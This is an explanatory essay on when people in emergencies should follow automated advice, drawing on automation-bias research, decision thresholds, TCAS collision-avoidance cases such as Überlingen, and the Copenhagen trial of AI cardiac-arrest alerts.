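# When to rely on AI in emergencies: trained judgement, prior knowledge and the limits of automated advice

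## Automated advice in emergencies: how reliance works and when to follow an alarm

Automated advice in an emergency is a warning, assessment or recommendation that software gives to someone who has to act quickly. Software that gives such advice but leaves the action to the person is called decision support. Pilots, emergency call-takers and doctors use it, and members of the public now get similar advice from chatbots. The advice is often right but sometimes badly wrong, and the person who receives it may have only seconds to judge whether it is right.

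Suppose a fire captain is searching the upper floor of a burning warehouse with a crew of three. A monitor connected to the building's heat sensors displays a warning that the floor is about to fail and an instruction to leave. The captain has twenty years of experience. The floor feels firm, the smoke is thin, and a worker is missing. Staying may kill all four firefighters if the warning is right, and leaving may kill the worker if it is wrong.

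### From informing to acting alone

The warehouse monitor recommends. Its makers could have given it less power than that, or more.

| Arrangement | In the warehouse | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| The machine informs | It shows the temperature beneath the floor | The captain, who also has to interpret the reading |
| The machine recommends | It warns of collapse and tells the crew to leave | The captain, who can refuse |
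| The machine acts unless stopped | It sounds the evacuation signal after ten seconds unless the captain cancels | The machine, if the captain does not step in |
| The machine acts alone | It shuts the fire doors and starts the sprinklers | The machine |

A machine supplements human judgement if it only informs or recommends, and replaces it if it acts alone or acts unless someone stops it. The distinction is less clear in practice. If a rule requires the captain to follow every recommendation, or the captain has no way to check one, the machine is in effect making the decision. A system that allows ten seconds for a veto also gives little real control to someone who is busy dragging a hose.

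Engineers have drawn finer scales, including a well-known one with ten levels. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, also divided a task into four stages: collecting information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. The warehouse monitor handles the first three stages and leaves the crew to carry out the action. Parasuraman and colleagues also stressed that automation changes what people do, besides taking work off them. For example, a captain with a monitor may stop testing the floor.

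### How experts decide in seconds

Fire commanders rarely have time to list their options, score each one and pick the best, as the textbook account of a decision describes. To find out what they do instead, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, interviewed 26 officers with an average of 23 years' experience about 32 difficult incidents, and identified 156 points at which an officer could have chosen differently. At more than 80% of those points, the officer recognised the situation as a familiar type and knew from that what to do. Officers compared two or more options at fewer than 12% of the points, and they rarely saw themselves as choosing between alternatives. Leaving aside one oil fire that burned for most of a week, they made 116 of 134 decisions in under a minute.

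Gary Klein, the psychologist who led the work, used it to develop the recognition-primed decision model. A commander matches the scene to a familiar pattern, which brings one plausible action to mind, and then imagines carrying it out. If the action seems likely to work, the commander gives the order. If it has a flaw, the commander adjusts it, and moves to the next most plausible action only if adjustment fails.

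Recognition can also mean noticing that something does not fit. In one of the incidents, an officer led a crew into a burning house, found what looked like the seat of the fire at the rear and put water on it. The water had less effect than it should have, and the house was growing very hot but very quiet. The officer had no idea what was happening but ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The real fire was in the basement. The officer credited a "sixth sense", but Klein and colleagues thought the cue was the mismatch between the heat, the quiet and the water's weak effect.

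The study examined how officers decide and did not set out to measure how often they were right. It relied on interviews, some about events more than five years old, and it did find errors of judgement. None of the local crews at the week-long oil fire had met anything like it. Their decisions turned into long group consultations, and they eventually called in outside advisers.

Daniel Kahneman had come to expertise from the opposite direction, through experiments in which intuitive judgement went wrong in predictable ways. He and Klein spent several years looking for the point where they disagreed. In 2009 Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, reported that they had mostly failed to find one. Both thought that an expert's intuition deserves trust under certain conditions:

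- The environment is regular enough to offer valid cues, meaning signs that bear a stable relation to what happens next.
- The expert has had long practice in that environment.
- Feedback on the expert's judgements has been quick and unambiguous.

Firefighting and medicine are fairly regular, but the future price of a single share is so irregular that no amount of practice helps people predict it. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the case of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, but he did not wash his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and made his own predictions come true.

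The list deliberately leaves out an expert's confidence. People feel sure when their information is consistent, even if it is poor, and a skilled intuition feels the same as a lucky guess. Experts also have gaps in their expertise. Kahneman and Klein give the example of firefighters in a skyscraper whose structural supports have unexpectedly lost their heat shielding. The firefighters are real experts, but they have had no chance to learn how such a fire behaves. The warehouse captain may be in that position. If this floor fails differently from the timber floors of ordinary houses, its firmness underfoot could be little evidence that it is safe, and the captain would feel no less certain.

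Kahneman and Klein concluded that algorithms clearly beat people in two different settings. One is where cues are weak and noisy, because an algorithm applies a weak cue the same way every time and a person does not. They cite a review of 136 comparisons, mostly from clinical psychology and medicine, in which the algorithm did better in 63, the human in 8, and neither in 65. The other setting is so predictable that people fail mainly through lapses of attention. But an algorithm needs favourable conditions too, including a body of similar cases, a reliable measure of the outcome and little chance that circumstances will change. So the captain's doubt about warehouses applies equally to the monitor. If its developers tuned it on house fires, neither the captain nor the monitor has a reliable basis for judging a warehouse fire, and agreement between them would be weaker evidence than it appears.

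*From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 25 emergency medical clinicians in the United States, who described falling back under pressure to the level of their training. It cites an earlier simulation of a cardiac emergency in which highly stressed paramedics still carried out well-rehearsed checklist steps, but communicated less well, performed worse overall and remembered less of the case. Checking a machine's advice takes deliberate effort, so unless responders have rehearsed it, it is probably one of the first things they stop doing under stress.

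### Relying too much and too little

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley supplied the standard terms for poor reliance on automation. Misuse is relying on automation too much, which includes following wrong advice. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped, often because of false alarms. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

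Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour. An operator may trust a system, for instance, but not rely on it because there is no time to switch it on. Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Too much trust tends to lead to misuse, and too little to disuse. A single level of trust is too crude, though, because a system may be good at one job and poor at another. Suppose the warehouse has many sensors above the loading bay and none in the basement. The captain should then trust the monitor about the loading bay but not about the basement. Lee and See call trust that follows such differences "specificity", which is different from the specificity of an alarm, discussed below.

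Compliance means acting on a particular alert. Reliance is broader and includes not acting because there has been no alert. A captain who stays on the floor because no alarm has sounded is relying on the monitor as much as one who runs when it sounds. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied both kinds of error as automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output instead of checking for oneself. Following a wrong recommendation is an error of commission, while missing a problem because the system failed to flag it is an error of omission.

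In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes a direct test in which 80 students performed a simulated flying task, keeping a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions for responding to them. Skitka told this group that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map were always accurate. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions that the gauges or map contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them.

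Even so, students with the aid did better overall, giving about 89 correct responses in 100, compared with 84 for students without it. An imperfect aid can therefore improve average performance while causing new errors. Whether it is worth using depends on how serious those errors are, and in Skitka's task every event counted equally.

A second experiment tried to remove the bias. Adding another crew member made no difference, nor did telling students that they must verify the aid's directives or printing the word "Verify" beside each one. Students who had the two types of error explained to them beforehand followed an average of 2.59 wrong directives out of six, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but the explanation had no effect on omissions. This pattern seems plausible, since a missing alert, unlike a wrong directive, gives a forewarned person nothing to check.

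These were students doing a task they had just learned, but professionals are susceptible too. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the research and found that complacency, the slackening of attention to an automated task while other tasks compete for it, affects experts as well as novices. Simple practice does not cure it, though experience seems to help. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI system's estimate in view. The AI generally improved their accuracy, but at a rate of about 7% they abandoned a correct first estimate for a wrong one from the AI. The more experienced participants relied on it less. A time limit did not make these reversals more frequent, but it did make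 them larger, because people under pressure moved further towards the AI's estimate.

Researchers often measure that movement as the weight of advice, (F − I)/(A − I), where I is a person's initial estimate, A the advice and F the final estimate. Someone who starts at 40%, sees advice of 60% and settles on 50% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. People typically give outside advice a weight of about 0.3. Using a related statistical model, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's figure had almost as much influence as the expert's own first estimate. An estimate can move part of the way towards the advice, but a crew must either leave a building or stay, so an emergency usually calls for a threshold.

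### When to act on an alarm

Let p be the probability that the emergency is real. Let B be the loss that acting avoids if it is real, and C the cost of acting if it is not. Acting gains B with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p, so on average it is worth doing when

pB − (1 − p)C > 0.

Rearranging gives the rule: act when

p > C/(B + C).

Suppose that a collapse in the warehouse would kill all four firefighters, and that the missing worker would die if they left while the floor was sound. Counting lives equally, B is 4 and C is 1, so the captain should leave once the chance of collapse passes 1/(4 + 1), or 20%. It can therefore be right to obey an alarm that is probably false. If the captain learned that the worker had already escaped, C would drop almost to zero, and even a very small chance of collapse would be enough reason to leave.

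How much an alarm changes p depends partly on the alarm's quality. Sensitivity is the share of real emergencies that it detects, and specificity is the share of non-emergencies that it leaves unflagged. If both are 90%, the chance of collapse after an alarm still depends on how rare collapses are, so it need not be 90%.

If the floor is about to fail in 20 of 1,000 fires like this one, the monitor sounds in 18 of those 20. It also sounds in 98 of the 980 fires where the floor will hold. So 18 of the 116 alarms are real. This share, called the positive predictive value, is about 16%, below the 20% the captain needs. If only 2 floors in 1,000 were about to fail, the same monitor's alarms would be right less than 2% of the time.

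Now suppose the captain notices that the hose is having too little effect and the building has gone oddly quiet. In fires with those signs, the floor fails in 100 cases out of 1,000. The monitor sounds in 90 of these and in 90 of the other 900, so an alarm means an even chance of collapse and the crew should leave at once. The monitor is no more accurate than before, but the captain's observations mean that collapse is now likely enough after an alarm to justify leaving.

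With these figures, an alarm multiplies the odds of collapse by nine, and silence divides them by nine. An alarm therefore justifies leaving if the captain already put the chance of collapse above roughly 3%, and silence justifies staying if the captain put it below roughly 69%. Between those two figures, the captain should follow the monitor. Outside that range, the captain should rely on prior knowledge. The range widens as the monitor becomes more accurate.

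That calculation assumes that the monitor and the captain provide independent evidence. If both are responding to the same heat, counting each in full exaggerates the danger. A monitor with no sensors in the basement would give no alarm about a basement fire whether or not the floor was failing, so the lack of an alarm should not change the captain's estimate of the danger.

Designers can reduce missed emergencies by letting an alarm go off on less evidence, but this causes more false alarms. Requiring more evidence has the opposite effect. According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, designers usually make alarms easy to trigger because they assume that a missed emergency is worse than a false alarm. By the threshold rule, that is often sensible. But people who hear many false alarms start to ignore all alarms, including the true ones, which is known as the cry-wolf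 effect. The paper also cites a 1985 finding by Sorkin and Woods that a person with an alarm may do better than the person alone only when false alarms are fairly rare.

A fire service can do these calculations in advance, since nobody does them in a burning building. It can then drill its crews on which alarms to obey without discussion, and on which signs, seen or felt on the spot, allow a captain to overrule an alarm.

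## Collision warnings in aircraft: when pilots are told to obey the machine

Airline pilots already have an alarm they must obey without discussion. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) tracks nearby aircraft and, if a collision looks likely, instructs the crew to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed. Pilots call this instruction a resolution advisory, but it overrides instructions from an air traffic controller.

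Engineers wrote the rules of TCAS by hand, without machine learning, but it is still the clearest case of a profession putting automated advice above human instructions. In *TCAS RA not followed*, Blajev and Drozdowski estimate that it cuts the risk of mid-air collision by a factor of about five, and by more if pilots comply better.

### How TCAS chooses a direction

Airliners carry a transponder, a radio that answers queries with the aircraft's identity and altitude. About once a second, TCAS queries the transponders around it. The delay before a reply gives the distance r to the other aircraft, and the change in distance between replies gives the closing speed v. The time left until the aircraft are closest is then roughly

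t = r/v.

Two jets six nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots have 24 seconds before they meet. TCAS makes a similar check on altitude, so an aircraft passing far overhead does not set off an alarm.

The first warning, a traffic advisory, comes 20 to 48 seconds before the closest approach, depending on altitude. A voice announces "Traffic, traffic", and the crew look for the other aircraft and prepare to manoeuvre. If the danger remains, a resolution advisory follows 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach. To select it, TCAS compares the vertical gap that a climb and a descent would each leave, allowing for the pilot's reaction time. The crew then hear an instruction such as "Climb, climb" and see the required vertical speed marked in green on an instrument. They have five seconds to start responding, and 2.5 seconds if the advisory later changes.

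When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units exchange radio messages so that one crew goes up and the other goes down. If both units pick the same direction at once, the one with the higher transponder address reverses its choice.

Advisories that tell one aircraft to climb and the other to descend protect the two crews fully only if both obey. Suppose two aircraft are at the same altitude and have 20 seconds to manoeuvre at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. If one climbs and the other descends, they pass 1,000 feet apart. If one crew ignores its advisory and stays level, the gap is 500 feet. If that crew does the opposite of what its advisory says, both aircraft climb or descend at the same rate and the vertical gap is zero.

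### When the controller and the machine disagreed

On 31 January 2001, a trainee controller in Japan was handling two Japan Airlines jets on converging paths. The trainee meant to tell one, a DC-10, to descend, but used the flight number of the other, a Boeing 747. The 747's crew began to descend. Seconds later, TCAS issued a climb advisory to the 747 and a descend advisory to the DC-10. The 747's captain could see the DC-10, had already reduced thrust and feared that climbing would stall the aircraft, so he kept descending. The DC-10's crew followed its TCAS advisory and descended too. The trainee's supervisor tried to intervene but called a flight number that belonged to neither aircraft.

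At the last moment the 747's captain dived beneath the DC-10. The jets, carrying 677 people, passed about 135 metres apart, and the dive injured about 100 people on the 747. Japanese investigators published their report in July 2002 and asked the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, to make clear that pilots should follow the advisory when it conflicts with a controller's instruction.

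By then the same conflict had caused a collision. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev Tu-154 carrying passengers from Moscow to Barcelona were both at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was working alone at two screens while a colleague rested, and noticed late that the aircraft were converging. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German accident investigators (BFU), reconstructs the last minute from the aircraft's recorders and radar.

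| Seconds before collision | Boeing 757 | Tupolev Tu-154 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS: "Traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "Traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | | Controller: descend quickly to 35,000 feet |
| 36 | TCAS: descend | TCAS: climb |
| 29 | | Controller repeats the order to descend, and the crew acknowledge it |
| 22 | TCAS: increase descent | |
| 13 | Crew report a "TCAS descent" to the controller | |
| 8 | | TCAS: increase climb |
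| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

The Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS throughout. In the Tupolev, one pilot pointed out that TCAS was calling for a climb, but another replied that the controller was "guiding us down", and the crew kept descending. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

The collision would probably have been prevented if both crews had followed the controller, or if both had followed TCAS. The controller had not ordered the Boeing to leave 36,000 feet, and if it had stayed there, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. If both crews had followed TCAS, the aircraft would have moved apart. The controller did not know that the Boeing was descending on a TCAS advisory, because its crew did not report this until 23 seconds after their first advisory, and the controller missed the call.

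The Tupolev crew had no clear rule telling them to follow TCAS over the controller. Their operating manual described the controller's instructions, together with keeping a lookout, as the most important protection against collision, and TCAS as an additional aid. According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, the investigators also criticised ICAO's rules as ambiguous, which had led national regulators and manufacturers to interpret them differently.

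According to Airbus' *Preventing mid-air collisions with smart automation* (2023), ICAO and national authorities gave TCAS precedence over controllers after the accident. ICAO's revised procedures took effect in late 2003. Pilots must follow an advisory even if a controller says otherwise, and must never manoeuvre against it. Once a crew report an advisory, the controller must not try to change that aircraft's path until the crew report that the conflict is over.

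Engineers also changed the software. Version 7.0 of TCAS could reverse an advisory that was not working, but it failed to do so when two aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other vertically as they climbed or descended together. Version 7.1 detects that one aircraft is not responding correctly and reverses the advisory to the crew who are obeying. It can do this only if at least ten seconds have passed since the first advisory and at least four remain before the closest approach, so it cannot help in every case where the other crew disobeys.

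EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA not Followed* (2017), a study by the European organisation for air navigation safety, sets out the limits of the duty to obey. A crew may refuse an advisory that would endanger their aircraft, and warnings of a stall, wind shear or approaching ground take priority over TCAS. Below about 1,000 feet above the ground, TCAS issues no resolution advisories, since a sudden descent there could be fatal.

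That last limit mattered on 29 January 2025, when an American Airlines regional jet and a US Army helicopter collided at about 300 feet near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. US investigators found that the jet's crew received a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before the collision. At that height, the system could not follow it with a resolution advisory, which is an order to climb or descend. The lack of a resolution advisory near the ground is therefore not evidence that the aircraft is safe.

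### How often pilots obey

*The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) measured compliance using radar recordings from a year of flights in busy European airspace, about nine million flight hours. An earlier summary, *Assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RA* (Drozdowski and Michalski, 2021), counted one advisory for every 6,567 flight hours. At that rate, a pilot who flies 700 hours a year would receive one about every nine years, too rarely to build the kind of intuition that Kahneman and Klein thought worth trusting.

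The researchers examined 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least eight seconds, but could not assess 144 of them because the radar messages lacked the necessary detail. Their strict test counted an advisory as followed if the aircraft had reached the required vertical speed after eight seconds without overshooting it, and only 38% met that standard.

Eight seconds is barely enough time for a pilot to react and bring an aircraft into a descent of 1,500 feet per minute. Standard assumptions allow five seconds for the reaction, and an aircraft in level flight then needs 3.1 seconds to reach that rate. A climbing aircraft needs longer. After experts raised this problem, the researchers added an adjusted test that accounted for the aircraft's initial vertical speed and checked whether that speed was changing as fast as could be expected.

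| Response | Strict test, 8 seconds | Strict test, 12 seconds | Adjusted test, 8 seconds | Adjusted test, 12 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% | 55% | 54% |
| Too weak | 24% | 17% | 31% | 28% |
| No response | Not separated | Not separated | 9% | 6% |
| Opposite | 34% | 17% | 1% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 11% | 4% | 11% |

The two tests' results differ most for opposite responses, the most dangerous kind. Nearly two-thirds of the advisories were orders to level off, typically given to an aircraft climbing or descending quickly towards its assigned altitude. Under the strict test, an aircraft still climbing after eight seconds counted as an opposite response, even if the pilot was already slowing the climb. Under the adjusted test, it counted only if the pilot had changed vertical speed in the wrong direction. Michalski and Drozdowski suspected that the strict test overcounted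 opposite responses, but wanted data recorded on board to confirm it. The 34% figure is therefore poor evidence that a third of pilots flew the wrong way.

Even on the adjusted test, almost half the responses fell short, mostly because they were too weak. On the strict test, the improvement after 12 seconds came mainly from advisories to level off. Pilots were following 22% of climb advisories at eight seconds and 21% at twelve. On either test, they correctly followed at most about a third of climb and descend advisories.

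Radar recorded pilots' responses imprecisely because the system updated its records every four seconds, the messages reporting advisories had no time stamp, and the vertical speeds were estimates. There were also too few close encounters to show reliably how much danger poor compliance caused. In the close encounters with descend advisories, the four aircraft that complied under the strict test passed the other aircraft at an average vertical distance of 407 feet, and the two that responded in the opposite direction passed at 60 feet. The study did not examine why pilots responded as they did.

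### Why pilots disobey

EUROCONTROL did ask in its 2017 study, and estimated a much lower rate of non-compliance, about 11%. The study drew on an online survey of 3,800 pilots, of whom 1,387 recalled an advisory in the previous five years. Those who gave a number reported at least 2,048 advisories in total, and EUROCONTROL estimated that crews had not followed 229 of them.

The gap between 11% and the radar results comes largely from differences in method. In the survey, pilots judged their own responses from memory, and a pilot who levelled off a few seconds late would probably remember obeying. Under the strict radar test, the same response would count as a failure. Pilots may also have been reluctant to report breaking a rule, and the survey covered only those who chose to answer. The 11% is better read as the share of advisories that pilots knew they had not followed. Earlier estimates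 ranged from 1% to 35%, depending on the data and what counted as "not followed".

Of the 131 pilots who gave a reason for not following an advisory, 45% had seen the other aircraft and decided to avoid it by eye. Another 15% said the advisory ended before they could respond, and 11% were close to the ground. Fewer than 5% said they did not trust TCAS, and fewer than 4% cited a conflicting instruction from a controller. EUROCONTROL thought that about 38% of the refusals might have been legitimate.

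Seeing the other aircraft is a weaker reason to ignore an advisory than it seems. A pilot has little chance to check that the aircraft in view is the one that caused the advisory, or to judge where it is going. In one incident, the crew of a business jet approaching an airport saw a small Cessna and ignored an order to climb, not realising that the Cessna was also descending. The two aircraft passed at the same altitude, 0.2 nautical miles apart. Following the order would have separated them vertically by more than 250 feet.

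A correct advisory can also look wrong. The crew of a Boeing 777 received an order to descend while another aircraft was climbing from below. The captain thought descending would bring the two aircraft closer and levelled off instead. But TCAS had calculated that the other aircraft would be above the 777 by the time they met, so it was safest to pass beneath it. The aircraft passed 100 to 200 feet apart vertically.

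The radar study also found poor compliance at high altitude, where pilots are less likely to see the other aircraft in time, so visual judgement cannot explain all of the poor compliance. Some crews probably intended to obey but responded slowly or hesitantly.

### Training the pilot or automating the response

After the radar study, associations of pilots and controllers called on airlines to consider making advisories a focus of recurrent training, FlightGlobal reported. The content of that training seems to matter. In EUROCONTROL's survey, 58% of pilots who had not followed an advisory said they were warned in simulator sessions when one was coming, compared with 46% of those who had followed one. This is only a correlation, but pilots who expect an advisory get no practice at responding to an unexpected one.

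Pritchett and Fleming (2013), at Georgia Tech, tested training more directly in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*. They put airline pilots in a flight simulator linked to simulated air traffic control, in a busy stream of arrivals at Dallas–Fort Worth. They urged the pilots to use their best judgement, so the experiments tested more than obedience to a rule. On average the pilots complied for 96.6% of an advisory's duration, but they complied fully in only 68% of runs. Changing the traffic display made no significant difference, but a training programme helped.

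Ordinary training tends to present an advisory as an isolated event, so pilots do not practise the choice the Tupolev crew faced between TCAS and the controller. *Training pilots for collision avoidance within a realistic operating context* (Fleming and Pritchett, 2015) describes training that exposed pilots to conflicting information from the two. In a study with 34 participants, this training increased compliance when such conflicts arose.

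Airbus instead let the autopilot fly the advisory. A traffic advisory puts the function on standby. If a resolution advisory follows, the autopilot takes the aircraft to a vertical speed slightly inside the green band, while the crew monitor it and can take over at any time. Pilots can also fly the manoeuvre by hand using guidance on their displays. In terms of the warehouse example, the system now acts unless the crew stop it, whereas before it only recommended an action.

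Crews usually let the autopilot respond to these warnings. Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* reports that, in more than 130,000 A350 and A380 flights, crews left the autopilot on in 91% of resolution advisories. That figure comes from the manufacturer and measures acceptance, not collisions avoided. In 2021, only slightly more than 30% of Airbus' A320-family and A330 aircraft had this autopilot function active, although others already had the equipment for it.

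Airbus also developed a separate function to reduce unnecessary alarms. It slows an aircraft's climb or descent when a traffic advisory sounds near the assigned altitude, which often prevents an order to level off. Pilots who receive fewer unnecessary orders should be less likely to ignore a real one.

Pilots can still switch off the automation that flies an avoidance manoeuvre. Pritchett (2014), in *Can we automate compliance to Collision Avoidance resolution advisories?*, describes a simulator study in which pilots let the automation fly the manoeuvre in 83% of runs. They generally disconnected it when the advisory was confusing or conflicted with the controller's instructions. *Attempting to automate compliance to aircraft collision avoidance advisories* (2016) reports better compliance overall with automation, but pilots disengaged the system in some of the situations where they had previously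 failed to comply by hand. In the 2013 experiments, automatic execution greatly reduced compliance with orders to climb through the other aircraft's altitude.

A newer family of systems, ACAS X, changes how the advisory is chosen. In place of hand-written rules, it uses a table that a computer works out in advance from a statistical model of how aircraft move. For each situation s, the computer finds the advisory a, which may be no advisory at all, with the lowest expected cost:

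J(s) = minₐ [c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) J(s′)].

Here c is the immediate penalty, which is very high for a collision and low for disturbing a crew, and P is the probability that situation s′ comes next. The sum is the expected penalty from everything that may follow. In flight, ACAS X estimates the current situation and looks up the best advisory in a table that does not change during the flight, so it does not learn from the encounters it handles.

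EUROCONTROL expected ACAS X to improve safety while giving fewer unnecessary alerts. Standards bodies approved the version for airliners in 2018, and other versions cover drones and helicopters. Smith et al. (2023) tested the helicopter version, ACAS Xr, with pilots in a NASA simulator. ACAS Xr can order turns as well as climbs and descents. Its early guidance on keeping a safe distance is "suggestive", so the pilot decides whether to use it, but its collision alerts are "directive" and the pilot must comply.

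### What justifies obedience here

That division fits the reasons for obeying TCAS. The system only has to keep two or more aircraft apart for less than a minute, using distances and altitudes that it measures directly. It does not have to judge whether the flight should continue or where it should land. The crew also has too little time to check its calculation. Obeying usually changes the aircraft's altitude by only a few hundred feet, so by the threshold rule even a small chance of collision justifies it.

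TCAS also has information that the crew lack. The warehouse captain's observations could justify changing the decision, but a pilot looking out of the window has much weaker evidence about a jet closing at several hundred knots, and cannot see what the other crew's TCAS has just ordered. The written exceptions cover the main dangers that TCAS cannot properly account for, such as a stall or rising ground, and pilots can learn them in advance.

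Coordination between aircraft is the strongest reason to obey, but it does not apply to every encounter. In 84% of the encounters in the radar study, only one aircraft received an advisory, either because the other had no TCAS or because only one needed to move. In those encounters, a crew could depart from the advisory without undoing another crew's manoeuvre. But crews cannot reliably tell within five seconds whether theirs is the only aircraft with an advisory, so they all have to follow the same rule.

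## AI that listens to emergency calls: Copenhagen and Seattle

TCAS measures distances and altitudes that pilots cannot judge for themselves. Software that listens to an emergency call, by contrast, receives the same conversation as the person who answers, so it can help only if it detects something in the caller's words that the person misses.

Developers first tried using AI on emergency calls to detect cardiac arrest, in which the heart stops pumping blood. A dispatcher who recognises an arrest can send an ambulance and tell the caller how to give cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), which keeps some blood moving until the ambulance arrives. But dispatchers miss about a quarter of arrests during the call. Only about one emergency call in 100 concerns an arrest, and background noise or confused answers can hide the signs.

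### How the software recognises an arrest

The Danish company Corti built a system that turns the sound of a call into a form of text and uses that to estimate the probability of cardiac arrest. It learned to do this from recordings labelled to show which patients had been in arrest, unlike TCAS, which follows rules written by engineers.

Blomberg, Folke and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest*, ran the system on 108,607 calls that Copenhagen's emergency medical service had answered in 2014. It recognised 84.1% of the 918 cardiac arrests, compared with 72.5% for the dispatchers. It typically recognised an arrest in 44 seconds, compared with 54 for the dispatchers, but it also raised more false alarms.

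The software and the dispatchers tended to recognise the same cardiac arrests. The software missed only ten of the 665 that dispatchers recognised, and it recognised 117 of the 253 that they missed, fewer than half. Calls that are difficult for a person are evidently often difficult for the software too, so its advice is far from an independent second opinion.

### The Copenhagen trial

That study used old recordings, so no dispatcher had to decide whether to believe an alert. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested the same model on live calls between September 2018 and December 2019. The dispatchers were nurses and paramedics with six weeks of extra training in handling emergency calls.

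During each call, the model recalculated the probability of a cardiac arrest every second from everything said so far. When the probability passed a fixed threshold, a computer randomly assigned the call to one of two groups. In one group, a conspicuous alert appeared on the dispatcher's main screen. In the other, the system recorded the time of the alert but did not show it. Dispatchers could ignore an alert, but if they accepted it, they had to send an ambulance and a physician-staffed vehicle immediately.

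The computer randomised 5,242 calls. The researchers excluded 4,588, mostly because a national registry showed that the patient had not been in cardiac arrest. Among the remaining 654, dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 arrests with alerts (93.1%) and 304 of 336 without (90.5%). The difference was not statistically significant (P = .15). Recognition took about 1.7 minutes in both groups.

Over all 169,049 calls that the model processed, it was nevertheless more sensitive than the dispatchers.

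| | Dispatchers | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity: share of arrests recognised | 77.5% | 85.0% |
| Specificity: share of other calls correctly left unflagged | 99.6% | 97.4% |
| Positive predictive value: share of suspected arrests that were real | 55.8% | 17.8% |

Blomberg and colleagues concluded that dispatchers had not complied with the alerts and should have received more training in using them. That may be true, but the trial also had little chance of showing a benefit. The researchers had calculated how many calls they needed by assuming that alerts would raise recognition by ten percentage points. Dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5% of the arrests, so even perfect recognition would have been a gain of only 9.5 points.

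The baseline was so high because the trial included only arrests that the model had flagged, and dispatchers recognised most of those without an alert. A more realistic goal would have been to halve the number of missed arrests. By the usual formula, detecting that improvement with the same statistical power would have required about 750 arrests in each group, more than twice as many as the trial had. The 95% confidence interval for the alerts' effect runs from a loss of about two percentage points to a gain of about seven, so a useful benefit is still possible.

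The same dispatchers also handled both groups of calls. They may have learned from the alerts what to listen for, which would have improved their performance when the alerts were hidden.

In the group with alerts, dispatchers failed to recognise 22 arrests, but they recognised about 90 others without starting CPR instructions. Some of those callers may have been unable to reach the patient. A better alert could not have helped with these 90 or so calls, because dispatchers did recognise the arrests.

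### Was it unreasonable to ignore an alert?

The model's low positive predictive value follows from how rare arrests are. There were 1,110 among the 169,049 calls. With a sensitivity of 85.0%, the model flagged about 944 of them. It also flagged 2.6% of the other 167,939 calls, or about 4,366. The share of its alerts that were real was therefore

944/(944 + 4,366) ≈ 17.8%.

Across the whole centre, dispatchers saw about five alerts a day, and about one of them was real.

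Even 17.8% is too high a figure for a dispatcher deciding how much weight to give an alert they disagree with, because it includes all the arrests that dispatchers recognised for themselves. The alert changed nothing in those cases, since it can affect the outcome only when the dispatcher would otherwise have acted differently.

In the two groups together, dispatchers missed 54 arrests that the model had flagged. They had seen the alert in 22 of those calls, and the system had hidden it in the other 32. The model also produced 4,283 false alerts. In 2,764 of those calls, dispatchers had already sent the full response for a cardiac arrest, so obeying the alert would have cost nothing extra. That leaves 1,519 calls in which obeying would have meant an unnecessary full response. When the model suspected an arrest and the dispatcher was not already treating the call as one, the chance that the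 model was right was only about

54/(54 + 1,519) ≈ 3.4%.

Acting on every alert would have meant about 28 unnecessary full responses for each additional arrest recognised. By the threshold rule, p > C/(B + C), this is worthwhile only if the benefit of recognising a missed arrest is more than about 28 times the harm of an unnecessary response.

Recognising an arrest does not guarantee survival, so B is much smaller than the value of a life. If recognition raised a patient's chance of surviving by five percentage points, recognising all 54 missed arrests would save between two and three lives, with about 560 extra responses for each life saved. Each extra response would occupy a crew and a physician whom another patient might need.

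So a dispatcher who ignored an alert was not clearly irrational. But it could also be reasonable for the ambulance service to require dispatchers to follow the alerts. The extra responses would have increased the number of ambulances sent with lights and sirens by 2.7%, from 56,449 to 57,968. Managers who know how busy their crews are are better placed than a dispatcher in the middle of a call to decide whether the service can handle the increase.

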